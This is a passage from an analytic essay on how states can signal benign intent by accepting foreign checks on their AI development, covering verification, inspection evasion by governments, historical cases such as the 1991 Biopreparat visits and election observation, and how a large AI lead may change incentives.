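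Quek also tested whether the kind of cost matters to people judging a signal. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27 if it was sunk, and from 4.45 to 4.91 if it tied X's hands. A cost of 2 did not help in either case. With instalment costs, the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 was too small to rule out chance. Only reducible costs helped at both levels, raising the average rating from 3.11 at a cost of 0 to 4.04 at 2 and 4.95 at 10.

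That is discouraging for foreign checks, since most of their costs are instalments. But the participants judged a threat, and people may weigh a reassurance differently. The wording also seems to have mattered a good deal, since the average rating of a threat that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four descriptions, even though the threat was the same in each. Comparisons between kinds of cost are therefore less reliable than comparisons between a high and a low cost of the same kind.

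### Why honest states pay too

A signal that only ties a state's hands does not hurt an honest sender. Yoder argues that such signals are common when states threaten each other and rare when they try to reassure. A leader who publicly vows to fight for territory, and means it, never suffers the penalty for backing down. But a state that reassures its rival by cutting its forces, passing up easy conquests or buying less efficient defensive weapons becomes more vulnerable to third countries, even if it is honest.

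Public promises are also less useful for reassurance, because hawkish voters seldom punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which breaking an assurance brought a weaker political penalty than backing down from a threat, or none at all.

A state that lets a rival check how it trains its models cannot be sure that a third country won't learn what the rival saw, so some cooperative states will decide the risk is too great and refuse foreign checks. The rival can then hardly tell their refusals from those of hostile states, as with the very intrusive check that only 15% of cooperative states would accept.

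Costs that fall on honest and hostile states alike may not deter the hostile ones. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they conclude that sunk and instalment costs are poorly suited to the task. A restrained United States and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would want this more because it would also gain the chance to dominate its rivals later. It would therefore accept any cost that the restrained one would. In the model, too, trust is worth more to the hostile state (14) than to the cooperative one (10).

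Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that a state forfeits if it breaks its commitment. A government that accepts a check could likewise deposit something worth 10 and get it back unless the inspectors find a hidden project. With a common cost of 6, this would lower the threshold above which the chance of exposure deters a hostile state from 20% to 16%. A deposit of 40 would lower it to 10%. But no deposit helps if the inspectors can't find hidden projects, and a cooperative state with muddled records might hesitate to stake so much on their judgement.

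Accepting inspections is weaker evidence of good intent when they are mutual, though reciprocity may be the only way to win political approval for them at home. Yoder notes that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the other side, because a hostile state would also sign one that helps it get ahead. Suppose that a look inside the receiver's laboratories is worth 1 to a cooperative state and 4 to a hostile one, which could use what it learns in an attack. The hostile state would then accept mutual inspections at any chance of exposure below 30%.

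### Transparency against security

Rivals would save a lot of money if they let each other inspect their arms and then armed less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can offer it a deal, attack it or arm in response. Under any deal, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

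Suppose that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60%. If the host can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance, the two sides can agree on any level of access that gives a chance between those figures. If the host becomes too vulnerable at 45%, they cannot make a deal, even though both would gain from one. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises when a state can arm quickly, when successful cheating would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the forbidden activity looks like civilian work. The chance the host can safely allow falls when other secrets are kept in the same place as whatever the inspectors came to see. Both problems are likely to arise with frontier AI.

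Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The host could allow enough inspection that cheating was no longer worthwhile. Neither side would have to trust the other, and the host's intentions would hardly matter. Monitoring of AI falls short of this, so a receiver needs signals of intent.

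Two of their historical cases show how a receiver can misread a refusal. In one, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and its Special Security Office. The office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Iraq was not a clear example of a cooperative state, since it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, but it was not hiding the weapons that those officials suspected.

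Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would have learned that the guarantee was worth little. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count without permission.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate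 Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors also had equipment that told missiles apart by their neutron signatures, but stresses that AI has no comparable way to detect potential harm in advance.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off is widespread. But it may not always be the main obstacle. Daley points out that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons also ran into ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls.

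### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. He places AI between two cases from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big cluster of chips is conspicuous, like a silo, because it needs so much power and cooling, but an outsider cannot tell what it is for, as with a fermenter.

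Monitors checking that a run stayed below the threshold might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training job itself, and each answer would reveal information unrelated to the rule. Daley therefore demands what he calls filterability. The system should keep evidence of compliance technically separate from the host's secrets, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. The host should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

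He doubts that anyone can achieve this completely. Even a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Fear of such inferences leads the host to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which renews the host's fear. Similar worries about espionage lay behind the superpowers' 1963 dispute over how many test-ban inspections to allow.

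Engineers have proposed several ways to reveal less. A secure processor beside each AI chip could check compliance with a rule on site, so details of the work never leave the building. Some facts could be proved with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, though Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that such proofs remain very expensive for AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world.

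None of this is ready for use against a determined government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the security features that cloud companies already use and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that many of the technologies it describes have yet to be built or seriously tested. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if two blocs do not trust each other's components, each could supply its own security processor, and the device could lock whenever the two processors disagree. They think this need not be prohibitively expensive, and give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

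### When revealing less strengthens the signal

Daley treats leakage as something to reduce. But reducing it makes intent harder for a receiver to judge, because the possibility of leakage is part of what deters a hostile state from accepting foreign checks.

If c is the common cost and d is the chance of exposure, then with the model's numbers the cooperative state accepts when c is below 10, and the hostile state refuses when c + 40d is above 14. A filter that protects secrets lowers c, which makes both states more willing to accept. If the filter also lowers d, the hostile state becomes more willing still. The table gives invented examples, with each state's gain if acceptance earns trust.

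| Check | c | d | Cooperative state's gain | Hostile state's gain | Who wants to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free run of the site | 12 | 0.40 | −2 | −14 | neither |
| Filter covering every chip on the site | 3 | 0.35 | 7 | −3 | cooperative only |
| Filter covering one declared run | 3 | 0.05 | 7 | 9 | both |
| Escorted visit | 6 | 0.25 | 4 | −2 | cooperative only |
| Escorted visit with sensitive screens covered | 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | both |

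Giving inspectors unrestricted access to the site has the highest chance in the table of exposing a hidden project, but no cooperative state would agree to it, so the receiver would learn nothing from a refusal. A filter that covers every chip solves this problem because it prevents most leaks of the host's information and is still nearly as likely to find a hidden project. A filter that covers only one declared run protects the host just as well, but it has almost no chance of finding a hidden project, so a state that has one could accept the filter as easily as a cooperative state could.

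Lowering the common cost of a check can stop it from deterring a hostile state. In the escorted visits, covering the screens leaves the inspectors just as likely to find a hidden project, but it lowers the common cost so much that the hostile state now wants to accept. To deter it again, the chance of exposure would have to rise above 30%. Where a check only just deters a hostile state, engineers who reduce the common cost by 1 must also raise the chance of exposure by 2.5 percentage points to maintain deterrence.

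A good filter therefore inspects everything but reports very little. The missile sensor came close to this at the factory gate it monitored, and a device that accounted for all the computing on a site would be similar. A device that certified only the runs the host had declared would miss a hidden second programme on other machines.

Even an excellent filter reports only breaches of the agreed rule and conceals everything else, including hostile projects that the rule does not cover. Suppose the rule limits the size of training runs, and the sender is using a small, legal run to build a tool for attacking the receiver's power grid. An inspector walking around the site might discover the project, but the filter would not reveal it, so the sender can accept the filter without risking its exposure. Acceptance may show that the sender does not plan to break the rule on large runs, which is useful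 to know but falls well short of showing benign intent.

Negotiators could respond by leaving one channel unfiltered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and backed by precedent, although their effectiveness depends on the loyalty of those who know about a violation. Suppose a filter alone costs each state 3 and has a 20% chance of exposing a hostile state, which would gain 3 by accepting. If interviews add 2 to each state's cost and raise the chance of exposure to 30%, the hostile state would lose 3 instead, while the cooperative state would still gain 5. The extra intrusion is worthwhile in this example because it reduces the hostile state's payoff by 6 and the cooperative state's by only 2.

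### What rivals can share at low risk

Cooperating on the safest subjects may reveal the least about intent, because it risks the least. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety work by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general or a rival's in particular, expose other secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm. They judged research on verification methods and writing shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

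Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. Evaluations are more sensitive, because the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also be used to improve it. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Joint tests may also require privileged access to the models. How much a test discloses also depends on its subject. Two rivals could compare how often their models produce false or biased content without revealing much, but tests of skill at cyber-attacks would involve military secrets.

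Watching a rival train and test its frontier models would mostly fall on the riskier side of this ranking. Cooperation on the safer side can still be valuable. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. But an aggressive Soviet government would have wanted those devices as much as a peaceful one, so accepting them revealed nothing about Soviet intentions.

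Joint research on verification is a partial exception. A state gives up little by agreeing to begin, whether or not it plans to cheat. As the work advances, a state that plans to cheat has more to fear from a device that might one day be installed in its own data centres. It could stall or, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, plant a backdoor that would let it feign compliance. The receiver can learn something from whether its partner helps fix the weaknesses that testers find or keeps giving reasons not to.

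## How a hostile state can accept checks cheaply

A hostile state can bargain over the terms of a check its rival proposes until it loses little by accepting. With the model's original numbers, it refuses if the chance of exposure, d, is above 20%. It can make the check safe by lowering d, or change the payoffs so that a 20% chance no longer deters it.

### Keeping inspectors away from the hidden project

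The simplest way for a hostile state to do this is to open one site to inspectors and do the important work at another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking the AI work that a state declares from ruling out undeclared work, which might be happening in a known data centre or a secret one. If a state agrees only to checks on declared work, d stays close to zero however thorough the inspections are, as with the filter that covered a single declared run.

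Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state evading a ban on large training runs might spread a run over many smaller data centres instead of hiding it at one large site. They therefore recommend tracking the chips, which pass through a narrow supply chain, rather than hunting for secret buildings. A receiver can then compare totals. If 500,000 advanced chips have entered the country and the declared sites hold 380,000, the state still has to account for the other 120,000, even if every inspection found nothing wrong.

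A state can also submit a well-behaved model for testing and use a different one. Scher and Thiergart consider making sure that inspectors evaluate the right model one of the main difficulties of foreign testing. A receiver should be wary of a host that offers test sessions but no way to establish that the model came from the training run the inspectors watched.

At a site that does matter, the host can lower d by choosing which halls the inspectors see, when they come and who they are. Suppose the inspectors have an 80% chance of reaching the right hall, a 50% chance of then noticing the project, and a 90% chance of reporting it plainly. Then d is 36%, and the hostile state refuses. If it can insist on friendlier observers who are half as likely to report what they see, d falls to 18% and it accepts. Newspaper readers would see no difference between the two visits. Such observers exist in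 election monitoring. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011), a study of why governments invite foreign election observers, notes that some observer groups have a reputation for approving every election.

Negotiations may expose a host that plans to stage the visit. It may fight hardest over the length of notice, veto inspectors who speak its language, or keep postponing visits for maintenance. The receiver can also ask for a small change on the day, such as seeing a different hall or interviewing a different engineer. An honest host may also refuse, perhaps because the other hall holds defence work, but it should be able to offer an alternative, while a host that has staged the visit may have none ready.

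### Changing what the state stands to gain or lose

Some routes make accepting checks more attractive to the hostile state without changing the inspectors' chance of finding its project. A right to withdraw at short notice does this by reducing the penalty. The state can benefit from the receiver's trust while the inspectors are far from its project, then cite a dispute and withdraw when they get close. Suppose it always sees exposure coming, and the penalty for leaving early is 4 on top of the lost trust, instead of the usual 26.

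Threats and rewards can make accepting checks more attractive relative to refusing. If a rival threatens sanctions that would reduce any refuser's payoff by 10, refusing leaves the state with −10 instead of zero. A reward worth 10 for accepting, perhaps access to foreign chips, has the same effect on the decision.

A state that is behind in AI may welcome mutual inspections because it learns more in the leader's laboratories than it reveals in its own. If what it learns is worth 8 to it, that exceeds the common cost of 6. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how high d must be to deter a hostile state under each of these terms.

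| Terms of the check | Hostile state's gain from accepting over refusing | It refuses if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 8 − 40d | 20% |
| Right to leave before exposure | 8 − 18d | 44% |
| Loss of 10 for refusing | 18 − 40d | 45% |
| Payment of 10 on acceptance | 18 − 40d | 45% |
| Payment of 10 after a clean inspection | 18 − 50d | 36% |
| Mutual visits that teach it something worth 8 | 16 − 40d | 40% |

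A receiver that has to give concessions in return for checks should give them late. It can remove most of the value of a right to withdraw by announcing in advance that it will treat withdrawal during an inspection as if the inspection had found a violation, though this rule would also punish a cooperative state with a genuine grievance. The sender's reaction to the announcement may help reveal its intent, as may its willingness to accept a long notice period or leave a deposit. None of this helps against a state that plans to cooperate only until it is strong enough to do without the receiver's trust.

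The timing usually shows when a state has accepted checks under pressure. It accepts soon after a threat or an offer, and cooperates less when the pressure eases. Iraq admitted weapons inspectors in 1991 because the ceasefire terms required it, so its acceptance was little evidence of goodwill. Pressure can still be worthwhile for the receiver because the inspectors may find something, but the receiver cannot count the acceptance itself as much evidence of intent.

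A state that mainly wants to catch up may reveal this by asking for more than it needs to verify compliance. Chip counts and usage logs are enough for verification, but a state trying to catch up would also want to know how the leader's engineers kept a difficult training run stable. The receiver could propose that a neutral country inspect both sides and report only whether they comply. A state that wanted reassurance would lose little by agreeing. However, even a cooperative state would like to learn from the leader if it were behind, so enthusiasm for mutual visits is better evidence that a state is behind than that it is hostile.

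A hostile state gives up least by offering checks that its rival will turn down. Suppose it proposes complete mutual openness, which would expose its project half the time and leave it 12 worse off on average. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will agree, and if the rival declines, the offer earns it goodwill worth 3 from other countries. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.5. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's government announced that it had invited 10,000 foreign observers to a vote in which he was the only candidate. According to Hyde, it invited no particular organisation, and nobody sent a delegation.

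The receiver can test such an offer by accepting it and naming a team and a date. If the sender then backs down, the receiver learns that the offer was empty. Backing down doesn't prove the sender is hostile, as the American retreat from unrestricted missile inspections in the 1980s shows.

### The Biopreparat visits of January 1991

The Soviet Union combined several of these routes when it opened four biological laboratories to a British and American team. It had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but kept developing them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the work. The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which badly needed Western goodwill and agreed to the visits.

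The Soviet Union's agreement to the visits was very weak evidence of peaceful intent. Refusing would have looked like an admission of guilt. The visits excluded the military's laboratories, and the hosts had months to prepare. In return, Soviet officials could visit American sites, where they hoped to find a programme that would justify their own. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, later described how his colleagues hid incriminating work, prepared cover stories and used up the visitors' time with long meals and speeches.

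The visitors nevertheless found chambers for testing germs as aerosols, some built to withstand explosions, and far more capacity for work on dangerous microbes than vaccine research seemed to need. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, although only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the virus. The hosts insisted that all their work was defensive. The team saw no finished weapons but concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

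In the model, inspectors either expose the project or miss it, but the visitors of 1991 left with strong grounds for suspicion and a flat denial. They also knew what to look for from Pasechnik's account. Without it, they might have taken the test chambers for defensive research. A hostile state that estimates d from what an inspector without inside information would notice may therefore accept a check that is riskier than it thinks.

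Mutual access had an effect Moscow did not intend. Alibek joined the return visit in December 1991, saw that the Americans had abandoned or converted their old weapons facilities, and concluded that they no longer had an offensive programme. He moved to the United States the following year and told American officials about the Soviet one.

This case resembles foreign checks on AI more closely than most, because a rival's experts inspected work with both civilian and military uses. The main difference is what a host can hide before the inspectors arrive. Removing an explosion-proof chamber takes a long time, but an operator can delete logs or move a model's weights to another site within hours. Racks of chips and power lines are as hard to remove as laboratory equipment, but they look much the same whatever they are used for. Inspectors of AI would therefore have to rely more on tamper-resistant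 records and on people willing to talk.

### When everyone invites observers

In 1991 it was extraordinary for a government to let a rival's scientists into such laboratories. But inviting foreigners can become a weaker signal once it is routine, as it now is in election observation. When the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked for observers for his country's 1958 election, the United Nations and the Organization of American States both declined to send any. By 2006, foreign observers were attending more than 80% of the world's national elections.

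Hyde traced the spread of international election observation through 1,759 elections in 157 countries from 1960 to 2006. She argues that no powerful government or campaign group had to push for it at first. Western countries increasingly favoured democracies with aid, investment and membership of international organisations, but they often could not tell which governments planned honest elections. Leaders who did plan them invited observers to prove it. Inviting observers was less risky for these leaders than for those planning fraud, whom the observers might catch.

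Once inviting election observers brought rewards, leaders who planned to cheat began inviting them too. From 1970 to 1990, countries that invited observers were more democratic than the world average, but the difference disappeared after 1990. In a typical year, there were concerns about fraud before about 40% of elections in developing countries. By 2006, observers attended nearly all elections that raised such concerns. Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia and Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus all sought reputable observers.

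In The Daily Universe's *Unintentional implications of international election monitoring are concerning* (2012), Hyde said that the early inviters "were almost all true democrats" but that the incentives for others to invite observers had grown. She also thought governments had become less likely to cheat directly and more likely to cheat indirectly and conceal it. In the terms used here, cheating governments had learned to lower d. For example, a leader who once stuffed ballot boxes can instead harass the opposition's newspapers for a year before the observers arrive.

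Meanwhile, refusing observers became much more damaging. When Egypt kept observers away from its 2005 presidential election, many outside groups dismissed the vote before it took place. After Iran's disputed 2009 election, President Barack Obama cited the lack of international observers as a reason for doubt. Beaulieu notes in *International Election Observation* that if a country does not invite observers, outsiders often judge it undemocratic before anyone has voted.

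Bayes' theorem gives the same pattern. Suppose the receiver initially puts the probability that the sender is cooperative at 0.4. While a check is new, perhaps 30% of cooperative states accept it and only 3% of hostile ones do. An acceptance then raises the probability to 0.87, while a refusal lowers it only to 0.32, since most cooperative states also refuse. Once the check is customary, 98% of cooperative states and 80% of hostile ones might accept it. An acceptance then raises the probability only to 0.45, while a refusal lowers it to 0.06. Refusals are now more informative than acceptances, but few states refuse, so the receiver usually learns little.

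A receiver learns something from a refusal only if it was unsure about the sender. For decades, nobody expected established democracies, such as those in Western Europe, to invite election observers or thought worse of them for not doing so. Chile invited observers while it was leaving military rule and later no longer needed to. Governments also form habits. In Hyde's analysis of elections from 1991 to 2005, a country that had already had observers had an 89% chance of having them again, compared with 27% for an otherwise typical country that had not. A receiver might therefore learn more when a state stops accepting checks than when it accepts another one.

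Election observers can make cheating harder even when the invitation to them reveals little about a leader's intentions. Before Zambia's 1991 election, President Kenneth Kaunda's government arrested opponents and dismissed newspaper editors. His campaign had to tolerate foreign observers and accused them of plotting to overthrow him. He lost and stepped down peacefully.

Accepting AI checks is unlikely to become routine as easily as accepting election observers. Election observers seldom learn military secrets and mostly do not work for the host's main rival, so an honest government has little reason to keep them out. The risk to secrets would keep some cooperative states from accepting AI checks. If hostile states also held back, acceptance would stay informative for longer. Only a few countries train frontier models, so receivers will not have hundreds of earlier cases from which to learn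 how states that accept behave. Election observers also have help from opposition parties, local reporters and millions of voters. AI inspectors would lack this help because these groups cannot see into a data centre.

The change could still come quickly if, for example, the countries that make advanced chips sold them only to buyers who accepted inspections. Nearly every buyer would then accept, whatever its intentions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if a state refuses to cooperate with a check, other states could presume it is breaking the rules, as they do with nuclear weapons. This presumption would be reasonable only once most cooperative states accept such checks.

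### When the worst offenders sign

So far, hostile states have accepted checks because they gave up little by doing so. The United Nations Convention Against Torture, adopted in 1984, may show how even a treaty that burdens its members can attract the wrong ones. It requires governments to make torture a crime and to try or extradite suspected torturers. Yet several researchers have found that dictatorships that torture are more likely to sign it than those that do not.

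*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2010) proposes that rulers of these regimes sign because they intend to break the treaty and want their opponents at home to know it. Signing makes torture more dangerous for a ruler who later loses power. In 1998, for example, British judges ruled that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, could face extradition to Spain under the convention. A ruler who is determined to stay in office and can easily repress people has less to fear. By signing and continuing to torture, he shows that he is confident of staying in power, and some of his opponents give up.

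In the model, autocrats differ in how much they lose by repressing, and signing multiplies that loss by k. If k is below 1.5, every autocrat signs and the opposition learns nothing. If k is higher, only autocrats who lose little by repressing sign, provided that the opposition would lose enough by resisting the government. The share who sign approaches zero as k increases. A treaty that raises the loss moderately therefore separates the two kinds of autocrat, but the more brutal kind joins.

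Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the prediction that rulers who sign stay in power longer, using data on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. Their estimates imply that signatories were about half as likely to lose power at any given time as otherwise similar regimes that did not sign. This fits the theory, but it does not show that signing discouraged anyone. Rulers who were already secure may have been more willing to sign, as the theory also predicts.

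Vreeland offers a less sinister explanation in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*. He argues that torture is more common in dictatorships that share power, for example by allowing several parties. People there have more room to oppose the ruler, so he has more opponents to torture, and the parties also press him to sign. On this view the signature is a concession to the opposition. Hollyer and Rosendorff, who see it as a threat, object that Vreeland does not explain why an opposition would want a signature that did not bind the ruler. The survival figures can't show which explanation is right, because a ruler who makes timely concessions might also last longer.

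The comparison with AI is loose. Hollyer and Rosendorff's ruler wants his opponents to know that he will break the treaty, while a state with a secret AI project wants its rival to believe it will comply. The convention also involves little inspection. Its monitoring committee can take up complaints only against governments that have separately agreed to allow them.

Penalties may still hurt the most dangerous state least. A country with its own chip factories and loyal allies could withstand sanctions that would ruin a weaker one. If that country is also the most tempted to cheat, raising the penalty may drive away cautious states before it deters this one. A receiver should also ask whom an acceptance is meant to impress, because a government might accept foreign checks to calm its own voters or win over a third country. Its rival would then be wrong to infer much from the acceptance.

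### Do agreements screen their members or constrain them?

If the members of an agreement behave better than other states, the agreement may have changed them, or it may have attracted states that would have behaved well anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) examined this problem for Article VIII, a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current business. Beth Simmons had earlier found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to impose such restrictions.

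In von Stein's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, the share of governments with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. She then built a statistical model in which unmeasured qualities, such as a government's commitment to open markets, could affect both whether it signed and whether it imposed restrictions. She estimated that these qualities accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect of signing. The remaining effect was a reduction of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that.

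Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened out governments that did not intend to comply. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, which took political effort that such governments were unlikely to make. Von Stein therefore attributed signatories' compliance mainly to this screening, whereas other scholars had attributed it to the shame of breaking a promise.

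In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can do both. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis that tempts it to break its word, but it will try harder to keep it because its reputation is at stake. The treaty might even have partly caused the improvement before signature, if governments lifted their restrictions so that they could sign.

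Simmons and Hopkins also found a fault in von Stein's method. One of her variables almost perfectly identified the countries that had already signed, which makes estimates from her type of model unreliable. They instead paired signatories with non-signatories that were similar in traits such as past restrictions and openness to foreign capital. In the year after signature, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the pairing does not remove the influence of traits that researchers cannot measure.

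Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined the dispute using a method that allows for unmeasured influences but makes weaker assumptions than von Stein's. They found that both sides were right, since Article VIII both screened its members and constrained them. The constraint was weaker than Simmons had first reported but lasted much longer.

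Screening is the more useful effect for a receiver that wants to judge intent, and negotiators could build it into an AI agreement by requiring states to pass checks before they receive its benefits. For example, a state might have to produce six months of chip accounts that add up across all its sites before its rival relaxes any restrictions. If each month carried an independent 4% chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance over the whole period would be about 22%, which is just enough to deter the hostile state in the model. A hostile state might respond by pausing its project for six months, but this would set it back in a race, and a state without such a project would not face that setback.

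The IMF had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Banks and traders soon notice when a government stops them from sending money abroad, so the IMF could see which countries were ready to sign. Investors could also punish a government that broke its commitment. Nobody outside would notice a secret training run in the same way, so the constraining effect that Braumoeller and colleagues found may be weaker for AI. That would make Von Stein's warning more serious, that signing may do little to keep a state to its commitment if the conditions that led it to sign no longer hold.

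## Why acceptance today may not predict conduct after a shift in power

The conditions that lead a state to accept foreign checks on its AI may not last. It might admit inspectors while its models are level with its rival's, then pull far ahead within a few years and no longer need the rival's trust. Its earlier acceptance could mislead the rival in three ways. The state may have been hiding hostile aims until it was strong enough to act on them. It may have meant well then and changed since. Or it may have accepted the checks because it feared its own AI systems, which is compatible with wanting to dominate everyone else.

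### Cooperating while weak

Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak. Stronger states can punish it, and if it reveals its aims early, they may act to stop its rise. Both dangers shrink as it gains power. Hostile and cooperative states therefore tend to behave alike during the rise. This is when stronger states most need to tell them apart, because they can still act against a hostile one.

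Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had not yet significantly challenged the American-led order. Some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have cooperated, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of its intentions, and the United States hedged by competing with it short of war.

In models of reassurance, the greediest states seldom wait. They want the prize so much that they try to seize it at once, even if this provokes opposition. A state whose rival has not yet seized anything could therefore be somewhat reassured. But a state cannot use an advantage in AI until it has built the system that provides it, so even a very greedy state would have to wait.

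In Yoder's account, receivers of a signal care mainly about the intentions of whichever state is gaining power. A declining state becomes less dangerous with time and has probably already shown its aims at the height of its strength. With AI, it may be hard to tell which state is gaining. The leader could pull further ahead if its AI systems speed up its research, or a follower could copy the leader's methods and put them to better use. Each government may think the other is gaining power and worry about its intentions.

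### What a larger prize does to the model

In the original model, trust was worth 14 to a hostile state, and a 20% chance of exposure was enough to deter it from accepting a check. Suppose trust is worth 100 instead, because a few more years without interference would let the state finish a system that could dominate the receiver. If the common cost is still 6 and the penalty for exposure still 26, its expected gain from accepting is

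100(1 − d) − 6 − 26d = 94 − 126d.

The inspectors now need about a 75% chance of exposing the state, which is hard to achieve when they depend on that state for access. The table shows how quickly the required chance rises, and how large the penalty would have to be if the chance of exposure stayed at 20%.

| Value of trust to a hostile state | Chance of exposure that deters it (penalty of 26) | Penalty that deters it (20% chance of exposure) |
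|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20% | 26 |
| 30 | 43% | 90 |
| 100 | 75% | 370 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3,970 |

The receiver would also have to impose the penalty before the other state became too strong to punish.

Higher stakes can also make a cooperative state more willing to accept intrusive checks. Suppose a distrustful receiver would attack, and a sender of either type would lose a further 20 as a result. Trust is then worth 30 to a cooperative state and 120 to a hostile one. The cooperative state would tolerate a common cost of 29. At that cost, a chance of exposure above about 62% deters the hostile state, which helps but is still a demanding standard.

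Raising the cost of a signal does not help when the signal carries no risk of exposure, as with the sunk and instalment costs that Patell and Guest reject. In their model, a state is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, attacking now to avoid a worse position later. Suppose war would cost each side 20, and an aggressive state would gain 80 by exploiting its advantage. A sunk cost would have to exceed 100 before the aggressive state preferred war to bearing the cost and pretending to be restrained. But a restrained state would accept a cost of no more than 20, because above that it would prefer war.

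Accepting foreign checks can avoid this problem only because the inspectors may find something while the receiver is still able to respond.

### How large the prize might be

Whether 100 is a sensible figure depends on what a lead in AI could achieve against a country with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely and need not fear retaliation, which makes the prize enormous.

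The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to confer such power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, and nobody could test the plan in advance. The other side could add decoys or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. A country with AGI might become very rich and have a formidable army, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear power, just as the United States cannot safely invade North Korea today. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two other sceptics, adds that if 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived a first strike, it could still do the United States unacceptable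 damage.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

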